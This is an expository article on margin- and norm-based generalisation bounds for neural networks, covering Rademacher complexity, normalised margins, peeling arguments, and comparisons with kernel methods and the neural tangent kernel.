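# Margin-based and norm-based generalisation bounds for neural networks, and how they separate networks from kernels

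## What a generalisation bound says, and what a kernel method is

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. In the classical theory, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, the bound is weaker when training picks from a richer family of models. For neural networks, richness in this sense grows with the number of weights. Modern networks have far more weights than training examples, so the classical bound is useless for them, yet they predict well on new data. Norm-based and margin-based bounds are one attempt to fix this. They depend on the size of the weights and the confidence of the predictions rather than on the number of weights.

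### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the problem famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights). The network got every training image right, and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network with the same settings. It fitted every random label, but got only 9.78% of the test images right, about the same as guessing.

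The gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. Both runs used the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser settings, so no quantity computed from those alone can explain why the network trained on true labels did well. With weight decay, the test accuracy on true labels changed only slightly, to 86.03%, and the network could still fit random labels.

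A network doesn't need to be large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. Their construction projects the inputs onto one direction, chosen so that the n projections z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ all differ. Each of the n hidden units outputs zero below its threshold and rises linearly above it. The first threshold is just below z₁, and each later one is between two neighbouring projections. The first input therefore activates only the first unit, the second input only the first two, and so on, so one can set the output weights one at a time to match each label exactly. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the network in the experiment had.

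### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

Suppose the n training examples and all future examples come independently from one unknown distribution. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. The sample complexity of a learning method on a task is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given test error. A function class F is a set of functions from which training selects one, such as all the functions that one architecture can compute as its weights vary.

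The gap between training and test error is easy to bound for a single classifier chosen before the data is seen. Its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it falls far below its expected value, which is the test error. With 50,000 examples, the test error exceeds the training error by less than 0.7 percentage points with probability at least 99%.

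This argument fails for a trained classifier, because the choice of classifier depended on the examples. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes the failure in terms of bad datasets. Each classifier has some bad datasets, on which its training error is misleading. These are rare for any one classifier, but they can differ between classifiers, and training may well end at a classifier for which the data at hand are a bad set. Uniform convergence rules this out. It holds when, with high probability over the draw of the data, training and test error are close for every function in F at the same time, including whichever one training picks.

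How many examples this takes depends on how flexible F is, and Rademacher complexity is a way to measure that. Flip a fair coin for each training input to get random signs ε₁, …, εₙ, each +1 or −1. Find the function in F whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over all coin flips:

R(F) = average over signs of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A class with only one function has complexity 0, since a fixed function agrees with random signs no better than chance. A class of ±1-valued classifiers that can produce every labelling of the inputs has complexity 1.

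The basic inequality turns this number into a bound. Let H be the class of error functions that belong to F, each equal to 1 where a classifier errs and 0 where it is right. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every classifier in F satisfies

test error ≤ training error + 2R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The last term is there because the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.022, so for datasets of ordinary size, whether the bound is useful depends almost entirely on the middle term.

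A small case shows how the size of the weights enters. Take linear functions f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most r. For given signs, the best w points along the signed sum ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ, and the agreement is r/n times the length of that sum. Now let r = 1 and take two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whatever the signs, the signed sum has length √2, so the complexity is √2/2, or about 0.71. If both inputs are (1, 0) instead, the sum has length 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. The average is 1 and the complexity drops to 0.5, because no function can give opposite signs to identical inputs. For n inputs of length at most B, the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, which leaves

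R(F) ≤ rB/√n

This bound does not depend on the input dimension d, which here is also the number of weights. With r = 10, B = 1 and n = 50,000, the complexity is at most 0.045, even if w has a billion entries. Linear functions output real numbers, but the basic inequality is about errors, so the next section uses the margin to connect the two. Norm-based bounds for neural networks are attempts to extend this calculation from one layer to many.

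The calculation gives a vacuous bound when F contains every setting of a large network's weights. Such a class fits all labellings, so R(F) = 1. For ±1-valued classifiers the error is (1 − y f(x))/2, so R(H) is half of R(F), and the bound becomes training error plus 1 plus the confidence term, which allows an error rate above 100%. Counting the labellings more carefully would not help. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky observe in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) that such an analysis cannot distinguish the class from the set of all possible functions.

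The solution is to use a smaller class, such as the networks whose weights have norm at most r. Since the norm of the trained weights is not known in advance, one can fix a list of k values of r before training, apply the inequality to each class with δ/k in place of δ, and then use the smallest class that contains the trained network. For k = 100 in the example above, the confidence term rises only from 0.022 to 0.030.

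This step matters for an ongoing dispute. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that many recent explanations of deep learning credit it with a preference for "simple" solutions, such as ones of low norm, when no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction. Norm-based bounds are theorems about classes of models, so the objection in that form doesn't apply to them. However, they don't show that training ends in a small class, which needs a separate argument. Uniform convergence may also be the wrong tool in some settings, but that concern can be discussed only once the bounds have been stated.

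### ReLU networks, homogeneity and two norms

The networks here are mostly ReLU networks. The ReLU function [t]₊ equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with L layers and weight matrices W_1, …, W_L computes

f(x) = W_L [W_{L−1} [ … [W_1 x]₊ … ]₊ ]₊

with the ReLU acting on each coordinate separately. The width m is the number of units in a hidden layer. For two layers and a single output this is f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ [uⱼ·x]₊, a sum over m hidden units, where uⱼ is the j-th row of W_1 and aⱼ the j-th entry of W_2.

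Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Scaling all the weights of an L-layer network by c therefore multiplies the network's output by c^L, a property called homogeneity of degree L. The formula has no constant offset at the output because adding one would break this property. Since c^L is positive, scaling never changes which class gets the highest score. The weights can therefore be made arbitrarily large or small without changing the classification error, and any bound that depends on weight size has to account for this.

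Two common measures of a matrix's size are the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has Frobenius norm √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, about 7.07. It maps the vector (1, 1), of length √2, to (3, 9), of length √90, which is a stretch by a factor of √45, about 6.71. It stretches no vector by a larger factor, so √45 is its spectral norm. The two norms are close here, but they can differ greatly in wide networks. The m-by-m identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, while its Frobenius norm is √m.

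### Kernel methods

A kernel method is a linear predictor on features fixed before seeing the data. The predictor is f(x) = w·ψ(x), where ψ(x) is the feature vector of the input x, and training chooses only w. For example, suppose the input is a point (s, t) in the plane and the features are s², √2·st and t². A linear rule on these features can separate the points with |s| > |t| from those with |s| < |t|, which no straight line in the original plane can do.

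One never has to write the features down. Zhang and colleagues give the argument for linear models. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of some training input's feature vector to w, so if w starts at zero it remains a weighted sum of those vectors, w = Σᵢ βᵢ ψ(xᵢ). The predictor becomes

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′)

The function K, called the kernel, acts as a measure of similarity between two inputs, and the prediction is a sum of similarities to the training points with weights βᵢ. In the example, K(x, x′) = (x·x′)². To fit all the labels exactly, we solve n linear equations for the n numbers βᵢ, and these give the w of smallest norm among all those that fit.

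Kernel methods can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, so the puzzle is not special to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues solved the kernel equations for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from raw pixels and without regularisation, and got a test error of 1.2%. They noted that when they first applied a wavelet transform to the images, the error fell to 0.6% while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Models with different features therefore cannot be ranked by the norm of w alone. This does not refute norm-based bounds, because the bound rB/√n also depends on the length of the feature vectors, which can differ between the two models.

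### The neural tangent kernel

Under certain conditions a neural network becomes a kernel method. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) identified the kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which has been the standard point of comparison since.

Start by linearising the network. Collect all the weights in one vector θ, with random starting value θ₀. Near θ₀ the network is approximately

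f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, though not in x. It is a linear predictor whose features are the gradients at the random start. In the two-layer ReLU network, hidden unit j contributes the features [uⱼ·x]₊ and aⱼx, the latter only if uⱼ·x is positive and zero otherwise. Each random vector uⱼ cuts the input space in two, and in the linearised network these cuts stay where they were at the start.

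The approximation is good only if the weights stay near θ₀, as they do in very wide networks. In the usual set-up, the output carries a factor of 1/√m, so if each of the m hidden units moves by about 1/√m, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. A wider network can therefore fit the labels while moving each unit less. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by order 1/√m throughout training. The theorem requires squared loss, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel that is strictly positive on the training data. They also measured the movement in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images for 2¹⁷ steps. The relative change of the first and last weight matrices shrank like 1/√m, and that of the middle ones like 1/m.

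Training produces a kernel predictor with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). Jacot and colleagues showed that as the width goes to infinity, this kernel stops depending on the random draw of θ₀ and stays constant during training. Their proof that it stays constant assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network matches regression with the NTK on any given input.

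Evidence on whether real networks work this way is mixed. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network, a standard image architecture, with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10. Its linearisation tracked it closely, and they suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, came to nearly the opposite view. They showed that a model need not be wide to be in this regime. If the output of almost any model is multiplied by a large constant and its initial output is kept near zero, small movements of the weights are enough to fit the data. They called this lazy training, and found that it made convolutional networks less accurate on images. The two results are compatible, since Lee and colleagues chose very wide networks and small learning rates, but the second is the better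 guide to the success of deep learning, which the kernel regime probably does not explain. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly argues that theorems about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) notes that weight decay also breaks the link to the kernel. A network trained with weight decay can move its cuts to fit the data. This raises the question of whether a network that changes its features needs fewer examples than one that cannot and, if so, whether a bound based on the size of its weights can prove it.

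## The margin and why it must be divided by the size of the weights

The margin measures how strongly a classifier's real-valued outputs favour the correct class, and the prediction is right when the margin is positive. With two classes, labels y = ±1 and a single output f(x), the margin of an example is y f(x). With more classes, the network has one output per class, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a cat gets the scores 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for ship, its margin is 0.5. If the same picture were labelled "dog", its margin would be −0.5.

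### The bound for linear classifiers

A linear function f(x) = w·x, with ‖w‖ at most r and inputs of length at most B, classifies each input by the sign of w·x. Shrinking w does not change the sign, so a limit on the length of w rules out no classifier. If the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, these functions can typically produce every labelling of the training set, however small r is, and the bound on the error rate is vacuous. For r to affect the bound, the loss must depend on the size of the output.

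Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use the ramp loss. For an example with margin u and a chosen threshold γ > 0, it is

Φ(u) = 1 if u ≤ 0, 1 − u/γ if 0 < u < γ, and 0 if u ≥ γ

The ramp loss is 1 on every error, so its average on new data is at least the test error. It is 0 on a training point with margin γ or more and at most 1 on any other, so its average on the training data is at most the share of training points with margin below γ. The basic inequality holds for any class of functions with values between 0 and 1, so we can apply it to the ramp losses. We then need their Rademacher complexity.

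The slope of the ramp is never steeper than 1/γ, so if an output changes by t, the loss changes by at most t/γ. Such a function is called 1/γ-Lipschitz. Talagrand's contraction lemma states that applying a 1/γ-Lipschitz function to the outputs of a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. For a single training point, this holds because the random sign is + or − with equal chance, so the complexity is half the largest difference between the losses of two functions in the class. That is at most 1/γ times half the largest difference between the outputs of two functions. For n points, the proof replaces losses with outputs one point at a time. The labels drop out because a fair random sign times a fixed label is still a fair random sign.

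The complexity of the linear functions themselves is at most rB/√n, as the previous section showed. (*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) even has a proof of this step that a computer has checked.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length at most r therefore satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin below γ) + 2rB/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

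For example, let B = 1, r = 10 and n = 50,000, and suppose that 1% of the training points have a margin below 0.5, 3% below 1 and 10% below 2. We apply the bound to each of these three thresholds with δ = 0.01/3, so that we can pick the best one after training.

| Threshold γ | Share of points below γ | Complexity term | Confidence term | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.179 | 0.024 | 0.213 |
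| 1 | 0.030 | 0.089 | 0.024 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.169 |

A low threshold makes the complexity term large, and a high one makes too many points count as failures. So the middle value gives the best guarantee here, a test error of at most 14.3%.

The complexity term depends on the weights and the threshold only through r/γ. Reducing it to ε takes n = 4r²B²/(γ²ε²) examples. For r = 10, B = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 160,000, and halving γ raises it to 640,000. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) gives the same rate with the average squared length of the inputs in place of B².

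The ratio y w·x / ‖w‖ is also the distance from x to the decision boundary, counted as negative when x is on the wrong side. A support vector machine, in its basic form, finds the shortest w for which every training margin is at least 1, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. The same bound covers kernel methods, with the largest value of K(x, x) in place of B², and it holds even if the feature vectors have infinitely many entries. A margin bound for networks therefore doesn't by itself show that networks have any advantage over kernels.

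For linear classifiers this theory is nearly complete. When all training margins are at least γ, the error shrinks like r²B²/(γ²n) up to a logarithm, which is faster than the rate above. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a bound that interpolates between the two cases and matches a 2020 lower bound up to a constant factor. The lower bound is for the worst possible data distribution, so a particular dataset can be much easier than the worst case.

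### Many classes

The same argument works for any class F of functions with one score per class. Let F_γ be the class of ramp losses that the margins of these functions produce. The margin lemma of Bartlett and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin below γ) + 2R(F_γ) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

(Their printed statement has ln(1/δ), but their proof gives ln(2/δ).) The lemma holds for any F, not only for classes of neural networks. The hard part is to bound R(F_γ) by a quantity computable from the weights. A larger γ makes the ramp flatter, so its value changes less when the scores change. Such bounds therefore shrink as γ grows, in the simplest cases in proportion to 1/γ.

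Contraction as used above applies to a single output, but here there are several scores. Earlier work handled each class score separately, which introduced a factor of √k into the bound for k classes, or 10 for 100 classes. Bartlett and colleagues avoided this factor by treating all the scores together.

### Why a raw margin means nothing

An L-layer ReLU network is homogeneous of degree L in its weights, so multiplying them all by c > 0 multiplies every margin by c^L without changing any prediction. For example, doubling the weights of a five-layer network makes its margins 32 times as large but does not change its test error.

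Dividing the margin by the size of the weights fixes this, as a small example shows. The two-layer network f(x) = [x]₊ − [−x]₊ has four weights, each 1 or −1, and computes f(x) = x. An input of 0.5 with label +1 has margin 0.5. If we multiply all four weights by 10, the network computes 100x and the margin becomes 50, but the sum of squared weights also grows from 4 to 400. The margin divided by the sum of squared weights is 0.125 in both cases. In the margin lemma, any class large enough to contain the rescaled network has 100 times the complexity, which cancels the gain from the larger γ.

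The size of the weights alone is no better a guide, since the same rescaling changes every norm. Training also tends to make the weights large. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity, so a network that already fits all its training data can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its weights. A norm measured late in training therefore partly reflects how long training ran.

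The solution is to divide the margin by a measure of weight size that also grows by a factor of c^L, which gives the normalised margin. Several measures have this property. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) divides by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) defines one version with Frobenius norms and another with spectral norms.

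The choice between dividing by ‖θ‖^L and dividing by a product of layer norms matters because rescaling the layers can change the weights without changing the function. If we multiply the first layer of the tiny network by 10 and divide the second by 10, the function is still f(x) = x, but the sum of squared weights rises from 4 to 200.02, and the margin divided by it falls from 0.125 to 0.0025. Dividing by ‖θ‖^L therefore penalises a network whose layers have unequal norms. The product of the two layers' Frobenius norms stays at 2, so dividing by it gives the same result before and after the rescaling.

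### Margin distributions in AlexNet

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether normalising the margin matters in practice. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier from 2012, without its normalisation layers or any regularisation. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and the same settings for every dataset. For each trained network, they plotted the distribution of margins over the training set.

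On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked much the same whether the network had learned the true labels or random ones. Dividing each margin by R‖X‖/n separated the two distributions, with the margins for random labels clearly smaller. Here R is the spectral complexity, a measure of the weights based on their spectral norms, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. If all the inputs have length B, the divisor is RB/√n, which has the same form as the complexity of the linear class. Since the inputs were the same and the raw margins similar, the network must have needed larger weights, as measured by R, to fit the random labels, a difference that counting parameters misses.

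The order of the other tasks was mostly what one would expect:

- On MNIST, where many simple methods reach about 1% test error, the normalised margins were far larger than on CIFAR-10.
- On MNIST with random labels, they were slightly smaller than even those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.
- On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The test error there was also large.

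The normalised margin distributions also settled during training while the weights kept growing. The product of the spectral norms rose from epoch to epoch even after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but dividing this product by the margin removed the growth. In a smaller test, Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise of scale 0.15 to CIFAR-10 training images. This changed the predicted label for 5.86% of the 100 images with the smallest margins, and for 0.04% of those with large margins.

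Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that weight decay barely changed test accuracy, but it is awkward for anyone hoping to use the theory to improve training. Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a regulariser that increases the margins.

The experiment is good evidence that margins need normalising, but weaker evidence that normalised margins explain generalisation. It covers one architecture and a handful of tasks whose difficulty was already known, and it compares the shapes of distributions without deriving a numerical guarantee from them. *Position* (2025), which criticises such measures, notes that some bounds fail to track test error.

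### Origins in the 1990s

Vapnik proposed large-margin linear classifiers in 1982, and the support vector machine grew out of that work. Bartlett (1996) extended the approach to neural networks in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*. Existing bounds required at least as many training examples as weights, yet networks often did well with far fewer.

Bartlett considered networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs are smooth and bounded, and assumed that the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. He proved that the test error exceeds the share of training examples that are not "distinctly correct", meaning correct with a margin of at least γ, by a term that for fixed γ is of order

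(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(log d / n)

up to logarithmic factors, where c is a constant. The number of units per layer does not appear, and the input dimension d enters only through its logarithm.

This does not contradict the known lower bound showing that the classical bounds are almost the best possible, because that lower bound applies only to methods that use the training data solely through the share of misclassified examples. Bartlett's bound also uses the size of the outputs. The classical measure of a class's richness is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Bartlett replaced it with the fat-shattering dimension, which also requires each output to clear a threshold by at least γ. For two-layer networks with unlimited width and bounded weights, the fat-shattering dimension is finite even though the classical measure is infinite.

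Bartlett also explained why ordinary training might produce such margins. Networks at the time were usually trained to minimise the squared error against targets of ±1, and an output with a margin below 0.5 has a squared error above 0.25. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have a margin that small. He took the theorem as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep the weights small. The AlexNet experiment casts some doubt on this advice but does not contradict the theorem, which depends only on the size of the final weights.

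*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998) used the same idea to solve a puzzle about boosting. Boosting trains many simple classifiers in turn, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines them in a weighted vote. On a benchmark called "letter", a vote of five decision trees already made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, and more than two million nodes in total, the test error fell to 3.1%, whereas counting parameters would predict that it should rise.

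Schapire and colleagues defined the margin as the vote for the correct label minus the largest vote for any other label. They scaled the voting weights to sum to one, which is again a division by the size of the weights. Between rounds 5 and 100, the share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% to zero. Schapire and colleagues proved that the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin γ or less plus a term of order √(log n · log N / (γ²n)), where N is the number of different trees available. This bound does not depend on the number of trees in the vote.

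Their proof shows why a margin reduces complexity. They draw a small number of trees at random, in proportion to their voting weights, and give each an equal vote. If the margins are large, this small committee nearly always agrees with the full vote, and there are few enough possible committees to bound the error of all of them with Hoeffding-type inequalities. The larger the margin, the smaller the committee can be. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were too loose for numerical predictions and explained only the shape of the curves.

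Another weakness of Bartlett's bound for networks is its dependence on depth. Doubling A multiplies the bound by 8 for two layers and by 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, for eight. According to Zhao, later bounds replace the sum of absolute weights with sharper quantities such as spectral and path norms. But *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still bounds the generalisation gap by a ratio of weight complexity to margin.

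## Frobenius-norm bounds obtained by removing one layer at a time

To apply the margin lemma, we still need to compute the Rademacher complexity of a class of networks. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most r, that complexity is at most rB/√n. A direct way to extend this to deep networks is to limit the Frobenius norm of each layer. For fixed numbers M_1, …, M_L, let F_L be the class of L-layer ReLU networks of any width with a single output, in which W_l has Frobenius norm at most M_l for every layer l. Let M be the product M_1 × … × M_L.

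### Peeling off a layer

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounded this complexity with an argument now known as peeling. Peeling bounds the complexity of an L-layer class in terms of that of an (L−1)-layer class, and repeats the step until only the inputs remain.

Fix the random signs ε₁, …, εₙ. The output layer W_L is a single row, so the agreement Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) is the inner product of W_L with the vector Σᵢ εᵢ [W h(xᵢ)]₊, where W is the matrix of the last hidden layer and h(x) is the output of the layers below it. The inner product is at most M_L times the length of that vector, so we need to bound the length.

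Its squared length is a sum over the hidden units. If unit j has weight vector wⱼ, homogeneity lets us take the length of wⱼ out of the ReLU, which gives

Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² s(uⱼ)², where s(u) = Σᵢ εᵢ [u·h(xᵢ)]₊

and uⱼ is the direction of wⱼ. The squared lengths ‖wⱼ‖² add up to at most the square of the layer's norm limit. They act as a fixed budget, and the sum is largest when the whole budget goes to the single unit with the largest s(u)². The width drops out at this point, since a million units can do no better than one.

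It remains to bound the largest |s(u)|. This is at most the largest s(u) plus the largest −s(u), and the two have the same average because the signs are symmetric. That costs a factor of 2. The ReLU has slope at most 1, so the contraction lemma lets us delete it, and u·Σᵢ εᵢ h(xᵢ) is at most the length of Σᵢ εᵢ h(xᵢ). One full step for layer l is therefore

average of max ‖Σᵢ εᵢ [W_l h(xᵢ)]₊‖ ≤ 2M_l × average of max ‖Σᵢ εᵢ h(xᵢ)‖

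After L − 1 such steps only the signed sum of the inputs is left, and its average length is at most B√n, as in the linear case. The result is

R(F_L) ≤ 2^(L−1) · MB/√n

For two layers this is only twice the bound for a linear function of norm M. For 20 layers the factor is 524,288.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, gave a simple reason to think that the exponential factor comes from the proof rather than the networks. If a network has one unit per layer, every matrix after the first is a single number. Whatever its depth, such a network computes the same kind of function as a single ReLU unit whose weight vector has length at most M. The complexity of that class is of order MB/√n, which does not depend on L.

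### Taking the logarithm last

The factor of 2 in a single peeling step is generally unavoidable. Golowich and colleagues found a way to pay much less for it when it recurs. They noticed that the peeling step still works if one applies an increasing convex function to the lengths on both sides, and they chose the exponential. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

n·R(F_L) ≤ (1/λ) ln [ average of max exp(λ Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ)) ]

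Peeling all the layers inside the exponential then leads to

n·R(F_L) ≤ (1/λ) ln [ 2^L × average of exp(λZ) ], with Z = M‖Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ‖

The factors of 2 are now inside a logarithm, so each layer adds (ln 2)/λ where it used to double the bound. The rest depends on how much Z fluctuates. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2MB, and a standard concentration inequality turns this into

n·R(F_L) ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + λM²B²n/2 + MB√n

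A small λ makes the first term large and a large λ makes the second term large. The best choice is λ = √(2 ln 2 · L)/(MB√n), which gives

R(F_L) ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · MB/√n

By the same arithmetic, the largest of 2^L random quantities with a common mean and spread exceeds the mean by roughly √(2 ln 2^L) times the spread. Adding them all up, as plain peeling in effect does, would instead multiply the mean by 2^L.

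| Layers L | Factor from plain peeling, 2^(L−1) | Factor from the exponential, √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9.3 |

Plain peeling gives a slightly smaller bound than the refined argument for two layers and a larger one for three or more. With B = 1, M = 10, n = 50,000 and 20 layers, the bound on the complexity is about 23,000 with plain peeling and 0.28 with the refined argument. For a linear function with weights of norm 10, it is 0.045.

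The margin bound for linear classifiers carries over to every network in F_L. Only the complexity term changes, from 2rB/(γ√n) to

2(√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · MB/(γ√n)

The bound depends on the weights only through M/γ, the inverse of a normalised margin, so we use it again later for maximum-margin networks. As with r earlier, we apply the bound to a list of values of M, here each double the previous one.

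The technique also works for other norms. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A, as in Bartlett's bound of 1996. The complexity is then at most 2BA^L √(L + 1 + ln d)/√n for any activation function that has slope at most 1 and maps zero to zero. For eight layers, doubling A multiplies this bound by 2⁸, compared with 2³⁶ for Bartlett's.

### Removing the depth factor

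A function that grows faster than the exponential might weaken the dependence on depth further, but its average would be hard to control. Golowich and colleagues instead removed the factor √L with an argument that relies on the layers being close to rank 1. A rank-1 matrix reduces its input to a single number before passing it on.

A special case shows why such layers must occur. Suppose there are no ReLUs, every layer is a diagonal matrix, and every Frobenius norm is 1. The network multiplies each input coordinate by the product of the corresponding diagonal entries. If every layer splits its norm equally between two coordinates, each entry is 1/√2, and the signal shrinks by a factor of 1,024 after 20 layers. The output stays away from zero only if nearly all of each layer's norm is on the same coordinate.

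Let Γ be a lower bound on the product of the layers' spectral norms. The ratio of a layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for matrices of rank 1. The product of these ratios is at most M/Γ, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r). Golowich and colleagues replaced that layer with its closest rank-1 matrix, which changes the output by an amount that shrinks like √(ln(M/Γ)/r). The new network consists of at most r layers with a single output, followed by a function of one variable with limited slope, which adds little complexity.

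The total is then roughly √(r/n) for the shallow part plus √(ln(M/Γ)/r) for the replacement, both multiplied by MB/γ. Choosing r of order √n balances the two and gives, up to logarithmic factors in n,

(MB/γ) · √(ln(M/Γ)) / n^(1/4)

Neither depth nor width appears in this bound, but it shrinks more slowly with n. Halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four. One can use whichever bound is smaller, but the new one is smaller only for extremely deep networks. With 50,000 examples, the two are equal at about 8,000 layers, if we keep the factor (ln n)^(3/4) and treat the unknown constants as equal. The result matters mainly because it proves that limits on norms alone can be enough to guarantee generalisation.

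Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, often removes the depth factor without slowing the rate. His bound also uses limits on the spectral norms. Let q_l be the product of the spectral limits of the first l layers divided by the product of their Frobenius limits, with q_0 = 1. Then

R(F_L) ≤ 15 · MB/√n · √(q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(L−1))

Each q is at most 1, so the sum is at most L, which recovers the √L bound up to a constant. If every hidden layer has a Frobenius limit twice its spectral limit, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which stays below 2 at any depth.

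Golowich and colleagues balance the term that comes from peeling all L layers against the fluctuations of Z, which are proportional to M. Sellke instead peels the layers in blocks and bounds the fluctuations again after each block. The output of the first l layers is at most B times the product of their spectral norms, so flipping one random sign has a smaller effect there than the Frobenius norms alone would imply, and peeling the layers above adds less to the bound. The factor √L remains only if nearly all the early layers are close to rank 1.

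### The product of norms

All these bounds contain M, which can itself grow exponentially with depth. Golowich and colleagues point out that a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer gives M = 2^L. For 20 layers that is about a million, and with B = 1 the complexity bound would fall to 1 only with about 4 × 10¹³ examples.

Rescaling the weights does not help, since it leaves M/γ unchanged, and the spectral norms limit how small M/γ can be. On an input of length at most B, the network's output is at most B times the product of the spectral norms, so no training point can have a larger margin. MB/γ is therefore at least the product, over all layers, of the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm. If this ratio of norms is 2 in every hidden layer, the complexity term in the margin bound is at least 2^L/√n, which exceeds 1 for 50,000 examples once L reaches 8. Sellke's improvement is largest when the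 layers are far from rank 1, but the bound is vacuous for deep networks with such layers.

No proof that uses only the norms of the layers can remove the product. The class F_L includes the networks with one unit per layer, which can compute any linear function of norm M on inputs that all lie on one side of zero. If all n inputs are the same vector of length B, these networks alone give the class a complexity of about 0.8MB/√n. Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for a whole family of matrix norms, though for networks deeper than one layer their construction needs an activation function that doesn't act on each coordinate separately. For the spectral norm, their lower bound has an extra factor of √m, so limiting the spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of width.

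### Convolutional and sparse layers

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a filter, to many patches of its input. The layer's full matrix contains a copy of the filter for each patch, so with P patches its Frobenius norm is √P times that of the filter. These factors multiply across layers, although the copies add no independent weights.

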